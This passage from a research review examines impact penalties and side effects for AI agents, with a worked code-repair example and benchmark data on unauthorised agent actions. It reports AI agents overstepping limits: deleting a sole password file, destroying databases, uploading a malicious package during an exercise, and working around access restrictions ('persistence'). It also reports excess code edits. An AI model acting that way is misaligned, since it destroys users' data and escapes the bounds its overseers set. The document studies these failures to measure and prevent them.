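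Impact penalties are also difficult to use in environments that are sensitive to small changes. If the smallest movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different world from doing nothing, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting. The better an agent predicts consequences, the worse this problem gets. Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over outside disturbances and comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, instead of comparing two exact histories. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had built this into a working penalty.

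They also propose that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. In the box puzzle, the agent would ask before pushing the box into the corner. This seems the most practical of the replies, since a person can tell poison from oxygen, but it depends on the measure assigning high penalties to the right actions.

### Use with language-model agents

Few researchers have applied these measures directly to language models. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary $Q$-values with scores from other evaluators and adjusting the penalty's weight during use. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, ranks an AUP penalty above the task, so the assistant's first action is always one with the least impact. This avoids choosing a weight,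 but if only one action has the least impact, the assistant must take it even if it doesn't help with the task.

Benchmarks for language-model agents tend to define side effects by permission instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked whether the agents made changes the user had not authorised. They did in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An action can be a side effect under either definition but not the other. Permanently deleting a file removes options even if the user asked for it, while an email to the wrong person may do harm yet leave nearly all of the agent's options open.

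## Impact measures applied to code changes and agents' actions

Repairing a program changes the world, as pushing a box does, so impact measures can score it too. None of the impact papers discussed above includes a worked example of a software repair, so the scores in this example are inferred from the measures' definitions.

### A faulty commit that other code depends on

Suppose that last week's commit changed how a shop's program reads prices:

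```python
def read_price(text):                     # before the commit
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))   # dollars

def read_price(text):                     # after the commit
    return round(float(text) * 100)       # cents
```

The commit moved the program from dollars to whole cents, but it dropped the code that removes commas, so "1,200" now causes a crash. Since then, colleagues have written the shop's invoice and refund code, which takes amounts in cents. An agent that receives a report of the crash can leave the code alone, revert the commit, edit the new line so that it removes commas again, or replace the function with a 25-line parser that also accepts dollar signs.

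A measure of changes in behaviour could use 100 prices, of which 88 are plain ("3.50"), 10 have commas and 2 have dollar signs. A measure of the ability to complete other tasks could use four jobs: invoicing an item at "3.50", refunding it, invoicing one at "1,200" and invoicing one at "$12".

| Response | Lines changed | Prices read differently from now | Relative reachability penalty | Jobs that work afterwards |
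|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Revert | 1 | 98 | At most 0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Local edit | 1 | 10 | At most 0.01 | 3 of 4 |
| Rewrite | 26 | 12 | At most 0.01 | 4 of 4 |

The revert and the local edit change the same number of lines, but the revert breaks every invoice. After the revert, the function returns dollars again while the invoice code still treats the amount as cents, so a $1,200 order is invoiced at $12. The agent could make the revert work by also changing the invoice and refund code, but then it would be editing three places instead of one.

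The reachability penalties are almost equal because version control keeps the old files. Count the current files as the state, and one edit or one revert as a step. Whatever the agent does, a single revert brings today's files back, so no version of the program moves more than one step further away. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that extra step costs at most 0.01. (The state must exclude the project's log, which grows with every commit. Otherwise every commit would count as irreversible.)

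Counting the jobs that work favours the rewrite, which is the scope expansion that a cautious maintainer might not want. Krakovna's team gives credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. Under that rule, leaving the code, editing it and rewriting it tie at two jobs, and the revert scores zero. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so the local edit has an impact of 1. The rewrite makes two more jobs possible and the revert makes two impossible, yet both have an impact of 2. These counts also assume that nobody edits the code again. If the agent may edit it before each job, all four jobs are only a few steps away, and counting jobs becomes as uninformative as reachability.

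The baseline matters as much as the measure. The behaviour scores above compare each result with today's program. If the baseline is instead the program before the faulty commit, the revert changes nothing, leaving the code alone and editing it each change 98 prices, and the rewrite changes all 100, so the revert looks perfect. This starting-state baseline fails here as it did in the sushi example, because other people's work since the faulty commit counts as damage to undo.

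Reverting would be a good choice if nobody had written the invoices or refunds yet. The agent can check this by searching the project for calls to `read_price`, which is more informative than any of the four scores.

### Edit penalties compared with impact penalties

Edit penalties have the same form as impact penalties, but Zhu and colleagues first subtract the size of the known fix, so the necessary edit isn't penalised. Relative reachability and AUP don't subtract the necessary change. In the shop example, a penalty on changed behaviour would be 10 for the local edit and 12 for the rewrite. Subtracting the ten prices that ought to change would reduce these penalties to 0 and 2.

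The allowance removes much of the pressure to do nothing, but it requires knowing the right fix in advance. An impact penalty could perhaps avoid this requirement the way Ke and colleagues' reward does, by comparing several plans that all complete the task and penalising each plan only for its impact beyond that of the least disruptive one. None of the impact studies discussed here tried this.

The distance measures are less alike. A measure of edited text gives the revert and the local edit similar scores, regardless of how each affects the invoices. It is closer to the crude penalty in the SafeLife experiments, which counted every difference from the starting grid, than to a measure of lost options.

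Coding agents that leave partly fixed code alone are probably only superficially similar to the agent in the box puzzle when its penalty weight is too high. A general penalty on edits would also have discouraged edits to correct code, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini edited correct code at least as often as partly fixed code.

Compensating code is more loosely connected to offsetting, in which an agent cancels its own success. Suppose a coding agent leaves `read_price` as it is and makes the invoice code remove commas from the price before each call. The workaround cancels an effect of the fault, which completes the task. That is more like closing the front door before the wind knocks over the vase, which people want an agent to do. But refunds still crash on "1,200", and so will the next feature that calls the function.

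### What version control cannot restore

Suppose the reverted program runs for an hour before anyone notices. One command restores the code, but customers already have invoices for $12. Suppose the original commit also included a script that converted the shop's stored prices to cents. Reverting the code leaves those prices in cents, so an item stored as 1200 sells for $1,200 instead of $12. Dividing every price by 100 repairs most of the data. But the conversion changed the price of a screw from 12.5 cents to 12, and without a backup nobody can recover the half cent.

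The author of a published package cannot control where it spreads. Anthropic describes an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during a security exercise that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet. Fifteen systems installed the package, and deleting it from PyPI would not by itself remove those copies.

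A reachability measure becomes informative again if the state includes inboxes, databases and other people's computers. It still can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Nobody can unsend an invoice, whether it is correct or mistaken, so both would receive the same penalty even though the user wanted only the correct one sent.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, therefore define the problem by permission. They call an action overeager if

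$$\text{action} \notin A \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{it changes the environment, or reads a sensitive location})$$

where $A$ is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or by implication. Unlike an impact penalty, this definition ignores the size of the change. Deleting an unwanted log file counts if the user didn't authorise it, and erasing a whole database doesn't count if the user asked for that.

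In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. The automatic check still passed, because the rubbish was gone. Projects usually keep password files out of version control, so a measure based on the final patch would probably also miss the deletion of `.env.old`, the only serious loss. They also cite two real cases, in which a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent erased a company's database and its backup in 2026.

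### What AI developers ask of agents

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in details that the instructions leave out, while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". A coding agent has to do both, because the person who reports the crash on "1,200" doesn't specify which line to change, and the agent must decide without breaking the invoices.

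On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. A revert that breaks every invoice would fall short of this, since the agent could have foreseen the result by searching for calls to the function. But the wording sets no limit on the size of an edit. OpenAI also wants models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case, and a model could take that as a reason to add an input check or to leave one out.

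Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The faulty commit would be a harder example, because the right answer depends on what other people have built. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the rules don't reliably describe what the models do.

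Anthropic's reports of misbehaviour show what it expects of its models. In its assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real systems during tests and everyday work inside the company, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a limit on access to data. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents.

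Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of these cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

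Both companies' statements are about boundaries and harm. A 60-line rewrite of a function the user asked the agent to fix crosses no boundary and may harm nobody, so these statements leave most over-editing to the model's judgement.

### How often agents exceed their permission

AI developers publish some measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026. In one test, the model had a total failure rate of 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a Claude Code test where the testers had written the start of the model's output, it behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. These figures measure different things,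 and none is a general rate of overeager behaviour.

The rates are highest when a task has no permitted solution. After the security incidents, Anthropic built an imitation of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30%. An agent given such a task should stop and report the problem, much as it should submit an empty patch for a stale bug report.

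Qu and colleagues studied more ordinary work, giving four coding agents 500 harmless requests that could each be completed without exceeding their scope. They recorded every command and file change. For the three models they ran in all four agents, the table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
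| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands stops to ask before it continues, while the other three let most actions through. Stopping to ask does not seem to have lowered its completion rate, which was 74.8%, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, though the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the scoring rules had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs the rules flagged were false alarms, all from one of the 24 kinds of scenario.

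Qu and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scope in the prompt on a smaller set of 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code. When they removed the paragraph that set out what the user had authorised, the overeager rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points on the larger set, where the prompt's style and the folder's contents also varied.

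In a related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), agents behaved overeagerly in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. The scenarios were chosen for their ability to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

### Do excess edits and unauthorised actions share a cause?

The most plausible common cause is scoring based only on the result. As *SNARE* points out, benchmarks that check task completion count a run as a success even if the agent also did something out of scope. A reward based only on tests can likewise give full credit despite out-of-scope changes, and Ke and colleagues found that their models' edits grew under such a reward. If developers use equally narrow checks when training agents to use tools, the reward does not discourage unauthorised deletions. Extending the explanation to tool use is an inference, since neither study trained a model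 and then measured its unauthorised actions.

Clearer instructions also help with both problems. Asking a model to preserve existing code makes its edits smaller, and stating what it is authorised to do reduces overeager actions. When Anthropic reran parts of one security incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The fact that instructions help with both problems is weak evidence that they share a cause, because models trained to follow instructions should respond to both kinds of instruction whatever causes the behaviour.

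The harness seems to affect overeager actions more than unneeded code, which suggests that their causes differ at least in part. Goel and colleagues found nearly the same amount of unneeded code per task in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6's overeager rate is five times as high in Claude Code as in Codex CLI, and 25 times as high as in OpenHands. A harness can block a command or ask the user about it, but there is seldom a reason for it to do either over an extra `if` statement in a file that the agent may edit.

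A model that keeps its code edits small doesn't always show the same restraint in its actions. Sonnet 4.6's excess edit distance was about half the average in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but its overeager rate was the highest of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. There may therefore be no single ranking of models by restraint.

The training evidence is also mixed. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model kept explaining away signs that its targets were real, and found no single root cause. Such reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, whereas the edits made by Ke's models grew. The comparison is limited because biased reasoning is only one factor in an unauthorised action, and the two teams trained very different models.

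One way to divide unauthorised actions is by what prompts them. In "persistence", an obstacle stops the agent from finishing as instructed, and it looks for a way around. Over-editing often happens without an obstacle, as when GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to fix an off-by-one error. There was no obstacle in the tidy-up that destroyed the passwords either; the agent finished the job and kept going. Cleaning up too much and changing settings that nobody mentioned are among the most common kinds of overeager behaviour in Qu and colleagues' data, and they seem the most likely to share a cause with over-editing.

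None of the studies discussed here measures both unneeded code and unauthorised actions in the same models. Researchers could do so by giving agents bug reports in projects that also contain tempting things to delete or reconfigure, then recording both behaviours in each run, with the harness held fixed. A correlation would not establish a common cause. To test for one, they could train one copy of a model with an edit penalty and leave another unchanged. If the trained copy wrote smaller patches and also deleted fewer files it had no permission to touch, the two behaviours would probably have a common cause. If only its patches shrank, developers would need to train against each behaviour separately.
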